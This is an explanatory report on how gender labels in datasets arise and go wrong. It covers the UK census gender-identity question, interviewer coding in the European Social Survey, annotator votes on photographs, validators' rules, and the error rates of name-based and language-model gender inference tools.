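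Scotland's question differed from the one in England and Wales in its wording, definition, examples and position on the form, so it isn't clear which of these helped. The examples did reduce the share of people counted as transgender who failed to specify their status, which was 16% in Scotland and 45% in England and Wales. They may also have steered people toward particular answers. "Non-binary" was the first example, and 0.20% of Scottish adults gave that answer, compared with 0.06% in England and Wales.

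### How the statistics office changed its mind

In September 2024 the Office asked its regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, to reclassify the figures from accredited statistics to "official statistics in development", and the regulator agreed. The regulator's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) concluded that the question had not worked as intended and that the Office had spent too long defending its estimates. The regulator found no evidence for some critics' claim that interest groups had captured the Office. It also admitted that nobody, itself included, had spotted the language risk beforehand.

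In its 2025 study, the Office grouped the "No" answers by how confident it was in them. It was fairly confident in 32%, where the write-in either differed from the person's stated sex or named an identity such as "trans man". It was less sure of the 45% with no write-in. The other 23% had written something that matched their sex, like the man in the example above. The Office linked part of the census to birth registrations and confirmed that it had wrongly counted some people as transgender, but it could not say how many.

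An uncertain answer can be correct. A transgender man who gave his sex as male and wrote "man" would be counted in the doubtful 23%, and many transgender people may have left the box blank. Even among people whose main language was English, 60% of the "No" answers were uncertain, yet that group's overall rate was almost the same as Scotland's.

Since nobody knew how many answers were mistaken, the Office tested a range of error rates to see which findings still held. If all the uncertain answers were right, 1.00% of people aged 16 to 24 and 0.22% of people aged 75 and over were transgender. If they were all wrong, the rates were 0.63% and 0.01%. The rate was higher among younger people in both cases, and Scotland shows the same pattern, so the Office stands by that finding.

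The Office for National Statistics withdrew its support from other findings. The census in England and Wales had suggested that transgender people were more likely than others to have no qualifications, but Scotland's census found the opposite. Of the people counted as transgender with no qualifications in England and Wales, 87% had given uncertain answers, so the finding probably resulted in large part from people having trouble with the question. The Office also advises against using its counts of trans men, trans women and non-binary people, but still considers the total, about 1 in 200, a fair indication of the size of the transgender population.

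The Government Statistical Service is still working on a better question. The Office for National Statistics' *Census 2031 topic consultation analysis and outcomes summary report* says the final decision on topics for the next census has not yet been made.

### Why a few mistakes spoil a small group

The census went wrong even though the vast majority of people answered correctly, because a low error rate in a large group can add many false entries to a small one. Mistaken ticks can outnumber a survey's few intersex respondents in the same way. Suppose 10,000 people fill in a questionnaire, 50 of them are transgender, and all 50 tick the right box. If 0.5% of the other 9,950 tick the transgender box by mistake, that adds about 50 people. The dataset then records about 100 transgender people, and about half of them are not transgender.

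This is a problem of label precision, the share of people given a label to whom it really applies:

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of respondents who are transgender, s is the share of transgender people who tick the box, and f is the share of everyone else who tick it by mistake. In the example p is 0.005, s is 1 and f is 0.005, so precision is about 50%. It depends heavily on f:

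| Mistakes among the 9,950 others | Wrongly recorded | Total recorded | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 60 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 2% | 199 | 249 | 20% |

The same mistakes have little effect on a large group. If 5,000 women and 5,000 men answer a question and 0.5% of each tick the wrong box, 25 women are recorded as men and 25 men as women, and both labels are still 99.5% precise. The Office for Statistics Regulation said of the census that wrong answers affect the data more when the target group is small.

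A larger sample would shrink the margin of error but not the share of mistaken answers. With 100,000 respondents, there would be 500 transgender people and about 500 mistaken ticks, so about half of the people recorded as transgender would still be there by mistake.

An online form can reduce mistakes by showing people their answers and asking whether they are correct, so that a researcher can count only those who confirm. If mistakes on the two questions were independent, the chance of making both would be 0.5% of 0.5%, or fewer than one person in the whole sample. The real rate will probably be higher, because someone who can't follow the first question may not follow the second, so it makes sense to test the wording on people with weak English before relying on the check.

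### Jokes and fear

Some people give false answers on purpose. A bored teenager may tick "transgender" in a school survey as a joke, and may also claim to be seven feet tall and to have four children. If 30 pupils do this in a survey with 50 transgender pupils, they make up more than a third of those recorded as transgender. Their other invented answers may then make transgender teenagers appear to drink or fight more than they do. Joke answers can do more damage per person than misread questions, because someone who misreads a question usually answers the rest of the form honestly.

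To find joke answers, researchers can look for respondents who give several very unlikely answers to questions unrelated to gender. They should choose the rule for excluding respondents before looking at the results, or they may delete people whose answers merely surprise them. The census office disregarded write-ins that did not refer to a gender identity and treated the question as unanswered. That would catch an obvious joke in the write-in box, but not someone who ticked the option as a joke and left the box empty.

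Fear has the opposite effect, because it leads some transgender people to tick another answer. Suppose 20 of the 50 transgender people in the survey of 10,000 do this. With the 50 mistaken ticks, the dataset records 80 people as transgender, of whom only 30, or 38%, are.

The two errors can also cancel out in the total. If 25 of 50 transgender people don't disclose that they are transgender and 25 other people tick the box by mistake, the survey still records 50, but half of them are the wrong people. A believable total is poor evidence that the individual labels are correct. The census total might be about right for the same reason. The people who left the question blank outnumbered those counted as transgender by more than ten to one, and if 1% of them were transgender, the count left out 29,000 transgender people.

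Where and how researchers ask can also change the answer. After the census, the Office telephoned a sample of people and asked them the questions again. Their answers on gender identity usually matched their census forms, but the match was much less common among those counted as transgender. Some of them had probably misread the form. Others may not have wanted to discuss their gender identity on the telephone with family in the room. The sample included fewer than 300 of them, and the Office did not think it could separate the two explanations.

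The original form also had a privacy problem. One person often fills in a census for the whole household, and the Office noted that this person may not know how a relative identifies, or may not report it. A teenager who has told only their friends will then be recorded as the gender a parent believes them to be. That entry is an externally assigned label, even though the column is headed "gender identity".

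Researchers can reduce these effects by letting people answer alone on a screen and telling them who will see the result. This is harder in an employer's HR system than in an anonymous questionnaire, since people may reasonably wonder whether their manager can see their answers. The same person could give a different, plausible answer in each, so a company that audits its promotions with HR data will miss people who didn't trust it with their gender.

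### When the platform supplies the answer

Researchers who recruit paid participants online often receive a profile of each person from the platform along with their answers. On some platforms the only relevant field is the sex on the person's official documents. Participants report this themselves, but it may not match their gender. A transgender woman may or may not have changed her documents, depending on where she lives, what the change costs and whether she wants it.

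The gender recorded on a US document can depend on where and when it was issued. When the National Academies panel reported in 2022, at least 14 states allowed non-binary entries on birth certificates and at least 18 allowed them on driving licences or identity cards. The rules for getting one differed, so a person's documents could list different genders. The federal government had also just begun to let passport applicants choose "female" or "male" for themselves, a policy that the Trump administration reversed in 2025. So two transgender women could hold passports with different letters because they applied in different years.

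The researcher can avoid most of this by adding a gender question to the study. The platform's gender field is still useful for recruiting equal numbers of women and men, though it may put transgender people in the wrong group. The analysis should use the answers to the study's own question, and the dataset should keep those answers and the platform's field in separate columns.

### What US federal surveys have stopped asking

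On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal forms that ask for a person's sex to offer only male and female, and barring them from asking for gender identity. León-Giraldo and colleagues counted roughly 360 data collections that dropped gender identity or sexual orientation content in response over the following year.

The US census and the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly study, had never asked about gender identity, so neither lost a question on it. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the first Trump administration blocked an attempt to add a sexual orientation question to the American Community Survey. Under Democratic presidents, the Justice Department had said that the government needed this question and one on gender identity to help protect people from discrimination.

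In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed new rules for the 2030 count. *New US Census Rules May Require Trans Americans to Disclose Birth Sex* (Davis, 2026) reports that the rules would keep sexual orientation, race and ethnicity off the main form and allow a question about biological sex, which could be mandatory. Critics say this would leave transgender people to choose between disclosing their birth sex to the government, lying and refusing to take part. The Bureau has until 1 April 2027 to send Congress its list of topics, and Congress makes the final decision.

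If some people do lie or refuse, the sex column will contain errors of its own, concentrated among transgender people. The missing questions also affect researchers outside government. The National Academies panel complained in 2022 that the US had no national count to check surveys of transgender people against, and the smaller federal surveys were the closest substitute. A company that asked its own users about gender and found that 1% were transgender would now have fewer official figures to help it judge whether its users are unusual or its question is confusing.

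## Labels assigned by interviewers, annotators and validators

In many survey files, interviewers filled in the gender column by looking at respondents, without asking them. Annotators label photographs in much the same way, without meeting the people in them.

| Who assigns the label | Procedure | Cues |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Records sex during the interview, usually without asking | Face, body, voice, clothes, often the name |
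| Annotators | Several people label the same photograph and the majority decides | Face, hair, clothes, and the setting of the picture |
| Study designer | Chooses the people or pictures and labels them | Name, title, "Mr" or "Ms", photograph |
| Validator | Checks finished entries and may change them | The original evidence, plus other entries about the person |

The cues available to the labeler affect how often a label matches the person's own answer. An interviewer who meets Robin in person hears her voice and probably knows her name, while an annotator has a single photograph showing her with short hair.

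### Interviewers who code by sight

Wysmułek found that interviewers supplied the gender entry in most of the cross-national surveys that documented its source. A common instruction was "Just write, don't ask". Methods could also differ between countries within one wave of a survey. In the 2011 wave of the International Social Survey Programme, the Dutch questionnaire asked "Are you a man or a woman?", while other countries relied on the interviewer, a contact sheet or a population register. Wysmułek warns that people who reuse such data often assume the gender column means the same thing in every country.

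Survey staff have practical reasons for not asking respondents their gender. Interviewers are not trained to ask, and some organisers fear that the question will offend respondents, a concern also raised in the Sullivan review. When Wysmułek presented this research at a conference, a survey manager asked why anyone would complicate a relatively easy matter.

Coding by sight also leaves very few blanks. The European Social Survey, a study of social attitudes that began in 2001 and runs every two years, instructed interviewers in its ninth round to "CODE SEX, respondent". IHSN's *European Social Survey 2018, Round 9* (2021), a catalogue entry for the data, lists 16,982 males, 19,033 females and no missing values. Either interviewers had no doubts about any of the 36,015 people, or they chose male or female despite their doubts, or somebody dealt with the blanks afterwards. Wysmułek notes that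 some survey producers may delete the whole record when sex is missing.

### Two labels for the same person

The eleventh round of the European Social Survey, in 2023, kept the instruction for interviewers to code sex and added a question for respondents. The interviewer showed them a card and asked which option best described them: a man, a woman, other, or prefer not to answer. The data therefore contain both an external label and a self-identified one for the same people, which is rare in a survey of this size.

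Trans Safety Network (2026), an advocacy group, compared the two columns using the survey's public data. It reports that Austrian interviewers coded 6.5% of self-described women as male and 1.3% of self-described men as female. In Germany and Iceland, the two columns matched for everyone who answered "a man" or "a woman". Mismatches involving the male code were 4.2% in Slovakia, 2.6% in Ireland, 2% in Cyprus and Hungary, 1.8% in the UK and 1.5% in Greece.

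The group also reports that 7.2% of the Austrians coded male had described themselves as women. That fits the other Austrian figures if the sample had about 1,180 women for every 1,000 men:

| | Coded male | Coded female |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 self-described men | 987 | 13 |
| 1,180 self-described women | 77 | 1,103 |

About 90 of these 2,180 entries, or 4%, contradict the person's own answer. Trans Safety Network argues that only unreliable coding by sight can explain this, and that interviewers tend to treat male as the norm. The organization is right that transgender respondents cannot account for the Austrian figures. If about one person in 200 is transgender, the table would include around 11 transgender people, so nearly all of the 77 women must be cisgender.

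It is less clear that the interviewers took these women for men, because an interviewer can see a woman and still press the wrong key. If such slips affected both answers equally, the error rates for women and men would be similar, but in Austria they differ by a factor of five. Slips could still cause a gap like this if they favored one answer. "Male" was code 1 and "female" code 2 in the round 9 data, so an interviewer who hurried through the background questions by accepting the first option would record women as men but record men correctly. A habit of treating male as the norm would produce the same pattern.

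The order of the questions also makes it hard to believe that interviewers mistook one Austrian woman in 15 for a man. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 11 Source Questionnaire* (2022) has lettered sections beginning with A, and the self-report was item E1 while the sex code was item F2. An interviewer who followed this order had already recorded "a woman" before coding the same person's sex, well into an interview of about an hour.

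Trans Safety Network cites a 1998 laboratory study by O'Toole and colleagues in which observers judged the sex of photographed faces with about 95% accuracy. Those observers had only a photograph, while interviewers also had a voice, clothes and a conversation to go on, so they presumably made fewer errors.

The perfect match in Germany and Iceland is also suspicious. If interviewers keyed the two entries separately for 2,000 people and made a mistake on 0.5% of them, we would expect about ten mismatches, and the chance of none would be below one in 10,000. The two entries were therefore probably not recorded independently. Trans Safety Network thinks interviewers in these countries simply asked. They may also have copied the earlier answer, had the person's sex on a list drawn from a population register, or used software that rejected contradictory entries.

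The group acknowledges that national practice may have differed, but it found no obvious explanation in the country documentation. The European Social Survey's *ESS11 Country Documentation Report* (2024) describes each country's sampling and fieldwork, but is unlikely to mention an interviewer's habit of quietly checking. According to the Norwegian data catalogue data.norge.no, respondents in Czechia filled in the questionnaire themselves, so there were no interviewers there to compare.

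Counting mismatches per interviewer would help distinguish between the explanations. Careless keying or a local habit would be the likely cause if four or five interviewers produced most of the Austrian cases, while misperception would be more plausible if the cases were spread across the whole team. Trans Safety Network reports its figures by country, not by interviewer, so its claim that the same bias probably affected every earlier round goes further than its evidence. Whatever the cause, about 4% of the sex codes in the Austrian data disagree with what people said about themselves, which matters to anyone using the data.

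The self-reports are not a perfect reference either. A mistake in recording item E1 also counts as a mismatch. The question did not mention gender, and interviewers were told not to clarify it. Across all countries, only 63 people chose "other", while 122 refused to answer. The sex code had only two values, so it could not match the answers of the 63 people who chose "other".

This kind of test will probably not be repeated. The question was part of a set that changes each round, and the survey is moving to self-completed questionnaires, for half the data in round 12 and all of it in round 13.

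### Annotators voting on photographs

COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs, each with five human-written captions, that researchers use to train and test image-captioning software. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 28,315 of the people shown. Workers saw a photograph with a box around one person and chose male, female or "unsure". Three workers labeled each person, and the final label was the majority choice.

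The workers labeled 47.4% of cases male, 23.7% female and 26.6% unsure, and reached no consensus on 2.2%. They contradicted each other most often about children, people with obscured faces, and people whose looks go against gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

Earlier researchers had labeled COCO images from their captions alone, using a program that searched for the words "man" and "woman" and dropped any image whose captions mentioned both. It labeled 5,413 images. The new labels agreed with 66.3% of these and contradicted 1.4%. Zhao and her co-authors judged that the other 32.3% could not be reliably labeled with one gender, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed people of different genders.

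When the program and the workers' votes each gave an image a single gender, they matched about 98% of the time. That figure leaves out the third of the images where the program had supplied a label that the picture did not support. A caption writer who typed "a man on a snowboard" was describing a scene, and was probably not trying to record anyone's gender. The program also missed many images, giving the right label to only 3,591 of the 10,780 that the workers' votes had labeled. Adding words such as "boy" and "lady" to the search improved its coverage and accuracy, but the labels were still incomplete and often wrong.

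### Labels for people nobody can see clearly

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used *REVISE*, their tool for finding skewed patterns in image datasets, to look for gender labels on people whose gender an annotator probably could not judge. The tool picked out people who took up fewer than 1,000 pixels and people in whom face-detection software found no face. In COCO, where REVISE used the caption-based labels, 77% of these images were labelled "male". In a random subset of OpenImages, another large photograph collection, the figure was 69%.

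The setting seems to have influenced the labels. For these hard-to-see people, "male" was 2.9 times as common as "female" in outdoor sports fields and parks, 4.5 times as common in outdoor transport scenes, and only 1.2 times as common in shopping and dining scenes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators default to "male" when they cannot tell. The percentages alone don't prove this. In the COCO recount, workers labeled two males for every female, so annotators who guessed in proportion would choose "male" about 67% of the time without defaulting to it. Men may also have outnumbered women on those sports fields. Face detection can also miss someone who has turned away from the camera but whose hair and clothes are clearly visible.

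Even so, annotators guessed many of these labels from the scene, and nobody can tell from the picture which guesses are right. Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators clearer guidance and removing gender labels from images where gender definitely cannot be determined.

### Study designers who use names and titles

When a dataset consists of public figures, annotators can use more than a photograph to label gender. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark to test commercial software that guesses gender from faces. It contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, based the gender labels on the person's name, gendered title, a prefix such as "Mr" or "Ms", and the photograph. The labels "female" and "male" mean that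 the annotators perceived the person as a woman or a man.

Names and titles make the annotators' labels a better test of the software, because annotators who saw only faces might repeat its mistakes. If a short-haired politician is listed as "Ms", the annotators have a reason to write "female" whatever the portrait suggests, and an answer of "male" from the software counts as an error. A politician has probably accepted the title used on an official website, so the label is fairly close to a self-report. But it allows only two answers, so a non-binary politician would have been labeled female or male.

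Other designers use less evidence. For IJB-A, an older face benchmark of 500 public figures, one person, either Buolamwini or Gebru, assigned the gender labels. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) reviewed 92 face databases in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, including one that took the gender of Indian film actors from the film website IMDb.

For *VISOGENDER*, Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) collected 690 pictures of people at work to test whether software links pronouns to the right person. They labeled "perceived gender presentation" themselves from cues such as facial features, clothing and hair, and acknowledge that a label may not match the person's identity. Because they needed equal numbers of masculine- and feminine-looking people in each occupation, they probably chose few pictures of people who were hard to classify. That would make the labels look easier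 to assign than they are in an ordinary collection.

### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers often defend assigned labels by showing that annotators agree, but annotators who all write "man" for Robin agree too.

Take 1,000 photographs of 500 women and 500 men. Twenty of the women have short hair, like Robin, and look like men to every annotator. Apart from that, each annotator clicks the wrong button at random on 2% of the photographs. Any two annotators then give the same label 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, adjusts for agreement by chance:

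κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.96, and pₑ is the agreement to expect from chance, about 0.50. Kappa comes to 0.92, and many researchers regard anything above 0.8 as very strong. The wrong labels are easy to count:

| Method | Photographs labeled | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1,000 | 39 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 21 |
| Majority of five | 1,000 | 20 |
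| Three annotators, unanimous labels only | 941 | 19 |

Voting removes nearly all of the annotators' random errors but not the misreadings they share. With three annotators, about 4% of the women and almost none of the men have the wrong label.

Requiring unanimity hardly helps. Scheuerman and colleagues report that PubFig, a database of public figures' faces, kept only the labels on which all three workers agreed. In the example, that rule discards 59 photographs, nearly all of which the majority would have labeled correctly, and leaves 19 wrong labels in place. Agreement also can't fix a bad set of categories. PubFig's two gender labels were "male" and "attractive woman", with no plain "female" label.

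Quality checks can have the same weakness. Before workers in the COCO recount could submit their answers, they had to correctly label a set of test images on which five annotators had already agreed. This keeps out careless workers, but it also favours workers who see people as those five did. Because 63.2% of the workers were men, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the workers' own gender mattered. The average difference between two workers' gender labels was 0.109 when the workers had the same gender and 0.112 when they did not. A different mix of men and women would therefore probably have produced similar labels. But if men and women share an idea of what a woman looks like, both will mislabel Robin.

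Detecting misreadings that annotators share requires evidence from outside the photographs, ideally answers from some of the people in them about their own gender. A subset with both self-identified and external labels is called a validation sample. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the women would include about four whom the annotators had labeled "man".

### What a validator may overrule

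A validator checks entries after collection and may have permission to change them. MORPH, a face database built from public records, contained 33 people whose photographs had inconsistent race entries. Without asking these people, its team assigned each of them the race listed for at least half of their pictures, a race judged by eye if there was wide consensus, or "Other".

The majority method would be a poor way to resolve conflicting gender entries because it could erase a correct record of a transition. If someone is recorded as male in three old photographs and female in two recent ones, all five entries would become male.

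A sound rule is that a validator may overrule a field only with the kind of evidence the field is supposed to record:

| Field | What the validator may do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified gender | Correct copying errors | The original answer, or a new answer from the person |
| Sex recorded at birth | Correct copying errors | The birth record or the person's answer |
| Perceived gender | Add another judgement | The same picture or meeting that the annotators had |
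| Inferred gender | Rerun the software, without editing by hand | The original input, such as the name or photograph |
| Visible facts, such as whether the face is in the frame | Change the entry | The picture |

When a dataset records perceived gender, a validator's impression is as legitimate as an annotator's. It should count as one more vote, because replacing the earlier votes would hide any disagreement. A validator who already knows how the person identifies should not vote, since that knowledge would affect the answer.

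The rule against changing self-reported gender to match appearance matters most for collections that combine photographs with people's own answers, such as Sony's FHIBE dataset, whose subjects reported their own pronouns. Suppose a file contains portraits and self-reported gender for 1,000 people. A clerk has mistyped five of the answers, and another 20 belong to women who look like men in their portraits. All 25 entries look wrong to a validator who compares answers with portraits, but changing them all would fix five errors and create 20 new ones. If the validator instead asked the 25 people to confirm their answers, the five errors could be fixed and the other 20 entries would stay as they were. If someone doesn't reply, the validator can check the original form for a copying error and otherwise leave the answer alone.

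## Labels inferred by software from names, faces and voices

Software can label far more people than annotators can, because it needs only a name, a picture or a recording of each person. Researchers use it most when they have a long list of names and no practical way to contact the people listed. The labels are guesses, and they are wrong many times more often for some groups than for others.

### From a name to a label

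A name tool starts with a reference list of people's names and recorded genders, such as US birth registrations. It calculates what share of the people with each first name are women, then returns "female" for names above a cut-off, usually 50%, and "male" for names below it.

*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses the name Leslie as an example. If 77% of the Leslies in a tool's name list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. A longer list would not help, since the name doesn't reveal which Leslies are men. A tool can also return the 77% itself, which is useful for estimating how many women a group contains, but most datasets need one gender entry per person.

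The 77% figure for Leslie holds only for people who resemble those on the list. Lockhart and colleagues mention that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. If the 77% came from the whole association, and the name's frequency among women was the same in every section, as was its frequency among men, then about 93% of the Leslies in the sex and gender section would be women, but only about 56% of those in mathematical sociology. The tool would give all of them the same label with the same score.

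The gender a name suggests also depends on place and time. "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, and some names that once belonged mostly to men now belong mostly to women. The most popular tool, genderize.io, draws on over one billion records from online sources in many countries, according to *The Legibility Gap* (2026). Its list is proprietary, so researchers can't check whether the people on it resemble the people in their study.

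### Whom the name tools get wrong

Lockhart and colleagues emailed people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 of them agreed to answer questions about themselves. The researchers ran the respondents' published names through four tools and compared the results with the respondents' answers. Genderize.io mislabeled 4.6% of the people it labeled.

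The software mislabeled women 3.5 times as often as men (roughly 7% versus 2%). Among Chinese scholars, it mislabeled 43% of the women and 13% of the men. It mislabeled every non-binary scholar because it returns only "male" or "female". Only 14% of the people contacted responded, so the overall error rate may not apply elsewhere. The researchers expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to be more stable.

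Much of the difficulty in inferring gender from Chinese names comes from writing them in Latin letters. 张伟 is a man's name and 张薇 is a woman's, but both become "Wei Zhang". English-language databases keep only the Latin version, and no tool can recover the difference from it. Spanish names usually indicate gender clearly, and they still do in English-language databases.

The direction of the errors also varies by group. Among the scholars whom genderize.io mislabeled, 76% of the Chinese, 88% of the Vietnamese and 46% of the Japanese were women. Correcting every group by the same amount would therefore make some estimates worse.

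The tool was wrong about 57% of the 97 transgender scholars, but 92% of those it got wrong were also non-binary. About 51 of the 97 were non-binary, which leaves four or five errors among the other 46, or about 10%. That figure is rough because the group is so small. The tool probably did fairly well on this group because many transgender men and women choose a new first name, and the new name usually signals their gender.

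### Three tools and 11,999 marathon runners

Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, ran a similar test on people from 137 countries. Marathon organizers publish each finisher's name, nationality and self-reported gender, so the researchers took the first 1,000 women and the first 1,000 men from races in New York, Berlin, Paris, Shanghai, Tokyo and Dubai. Dubai had too few women, so the rest came from Abu Dhabi. The researchers dropped one man whose name was missing. The sample contains no non-binary runners, so the test can't measure how the tools classify them.

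| Tool | Runners | Labeled women | Labeled men | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 6,000 women | 5,695 | 305 | 0 |
| | 5,999 men | 272 | 5,727 | 0 |
| genderize.io | 6,000 women | 5,434 | 562 | 4 |
| | 5,999 men | 380 | 5,608 | 11 |
| Gender API | 6,000 women | 5,262 | 723 | 15 |
| | 5,999 men | 280 | 5,697 | 22 |

NamSor made about as many mistakes with women as with men. Gender API mislabeled 12% of the women and 5% of the men, so it would label 46% of the runners as women when half were women.

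With missing labels counted as errors, NamSor's error rate was 0.4% for the European runners and 12.8% for the Asian runners. The rates were 2.4% and 17.3% for genderize.io, and 2.4% and 18.6% for Gender API. Runners from Asia made up around a third of the sample but accounted for about nine in ten of NamSor's errors. For runners from China alone, the three tools had error rates of 23% to 28%.

A single accuracy figure can therefore depend more on who is in the sample than on the tool. In an earlier study of doctors in Switzerland, most of them from Western Europe, Gender API's error rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.7% for the marathon runners. Giving the tools each runner's nationality lowered Gender API's error rate to 7.5% and made no real difference to NamSor's.

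### What a stricter cut-off does

A researcher can raise the cut-off so that the tool labels only the names with high scores. This reduces misclassification, meaning labels that contradict the person's own answer, but increases nonclassification, meaning people who get no label. Sebo and colleagues tried it with NamSor. These are the results with no cut-off and with a cut-off of 90%, with the second column worked out from their error rates:

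| | No cut-off | 90% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 11,422 | about 9,390 |
| Wrong label | 577 | about 100 |
| No label | 0 | about 2,500 |

The stricter cut-off removed about 475 wrong labels and about 2,030 correct ones. Among the runners who still had a label, the share with a wrong one fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. But Sebo and colleagues also count a missing label as an error, and by that measure the error rate rose from 4.8% to 21.7%.

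Whether a missing label is as bad as a wrong one depends on the use. In a letter, leaving out "Mr" or "Ms" is much better than using the wrong one. In research, people without labels usually drop out of the analysis, and they are not a random sample. The marathon cut-offs mostly removed people from Asia. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) inferred the gender of scientific authors and left about 16% to 17% of them unlabeled. Gender was hard to infer for about half of the names from mainland China, South Korea and Taiwan.

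Suppose a study has 800 European authors and 200 Chinese ones, and the cut-off removes half of the Chinese authors and none of the Europeans. The Chinese share falls from 20% to 11%. Any result about "women in the sample" then mostly describes European women, even if every remaining label is correct.

*Causal Language in Observational Studies* required a score above 0.83 to label a name male but only 0.71 to label it female, because three quarters of the names its tool had learned from were male. With these cut-offs, the tool correctly identified 86% of both the men and the women in a test set. Using separate cut-offs makes the errors more even between men and women but does not help with the Chinese names. Lockhart and colleagues repeated their own analysis with a cut-off of 99%, and large differences between groups remained.

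They also suggest that tools should distinguish two reasons for returning "unknown". Robin gets no label because the list contains many Robins of both genders, and a longer list wouldn't change that. A very rare name may get no label because the list has hardly any records of it, and a longer list might help.

### Testing guesses against guesses

Most published tests of tools that infer gender from names do not use self-reported gender. A common method is to have people guess gender from the same names and count how often the tool agrees. Suppose a dataset contains 100 people listed as "Wei Zhang", of whom 55 are men and 45 are women. The tool labels them all men, and so does a person who sees only the names. The tool's measured accuracy is 100%, even though it mislabeled 45 people.

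*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared a tool called genderComputer with human guesses on 440 user names from a programming forum, and the two matched 84% of the time. People disagreed with the tool about 18 of the 44 names it called female. After checking these 18 by hand, the researchers agreed with the tool on nine, which raised its score to 86%. They concluded that the human evaluation supported the tool's reliability, but it showed only that people and the tool interpret names in similar ways.

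A reference label can itself come partly from a name tool. Sebo and colleagues describe a 2024 test by VanHelene and co-authors on 32,968 cancer researchers, whose "true" gender came from a mix of automated first-name matching, web searches and discussion. Genderize.io scored 96.6%, compared with 92% on the marathon runners. Testing a name tool against labels based partly on name matching may explain only part of the difference, because the two groups of people also differ.

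An external reference is a better check on the software when it uses information the software doesn't have. *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (2025), a study of a site where people share AI models, tested software that had only names and locations against labels the researchers assigned using profile photographs, posts and academic pages. A photograph can show that a particular Wei Zhang looks like a woman, so this test can catch mistakes that a second guess from the name would miss. It still measures perceived gender. If the researchers mistake a woman named Robin for a man because of her photograph, software that correctly labels her a woman will be marked wrong.

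### Language models and Chinese names

Researchers have begun to ask language models to guess gender from names. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested three language models on 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. They took the number of women and men with each name from a register of about 30 million company shareholders, and scored each label by whether it matched the gender of most people with that name.

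| Tool | Share of names labeled | Correct among those labeled | Correct on names genderize.io also labeled | genderize.io on the same names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Haiku answered "Unknown" for almost 92% of the names, which makes it appear 15 points more accurate than genderize.io. On the 735 names that both tools labeled, they were equally accurate, so Haiku's lead came from leaving out the hard ones. Gemini kept a lead of about seven points over genderize.io on shared names, though it labeled only 28% of the list. Qwen, a small model that runs on a local computer, behaved much like Haiku. In effect, the models applied a strict cut-off without being instructed to.

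At best, a tool could correctly classify 79.7% of the people with these names, by always choosing each name's majority gender. For the most ambiguous names, every tool classified only 51% or 52% of people correctly, little better than tossing a coin.

Pipal and colleagues also tested the tools on 300 political science authors, most of them with Western names. Every tool matched a research assistant's label for 97% or 98% of the authors it labeled, and the language models labeled some authors whom genderize.io could not. The assistant worked from public profiles, so these figures measure agreement with perceived gender. This test does not show how badly the same tools do on Chinese names.

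### When to infer gender from a name

Lockhart and colleagues draw five principles from their results:

1. Be willing to refuse. Researchers do not usually guess sexuality or disability from names, though the data might be useful, and they should not assume that gender is different.
2. Match the method to the question. Names suit studies of how people treat one another, but not studies of identity, legal status or biology.
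3. Fit the tool to the population. One team predicted how religious families were in an Indonesian district from whether they gave their children Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic names, which would not work in most other places.
4. Label only the groups for which the tool is accurate.
5. Publish totals instead of individual labels, and survey part of the same population to find out how far off the totals are.

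A study that followed the fourth principle would leave out most Chinese names and could not support any conclusions about Chinese women. Lockhart and colleagues accept this limitation and say that some worthwhile questions cannot be studied with these tools.

*Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* infers gender from names because its dataset is too large to survey everyone in it, but it publishes figures only for whole communities of researchers.

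Researchers who study these tools disagree about whether to use them, and some have changed their emphasis. In *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018), Santamaría and Mihaljević preferred self-identification but called automated inference unavoidable in large historical studies. A year later, they and two co-authors wrote that a gender-inclusive analysis of publications cannot use names or photographs as proxies for gender. The two positions are compatible, because a study of dead authors may have only their names as evidence and will still miss any who were not men or women.

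### Faces

Face classifiers also return one of two labels. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, describe the usual steps. The software finds the face, crops the picture, and adjusts its size and lighting. It then measures features such as the positions of points around the eyes, lips and jaw, and chooses the label whose training examples had similar measurements. Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that these features are at best correlated with sex, and that hair and make-up, which are part of how people express gender, also seem to influence the result.

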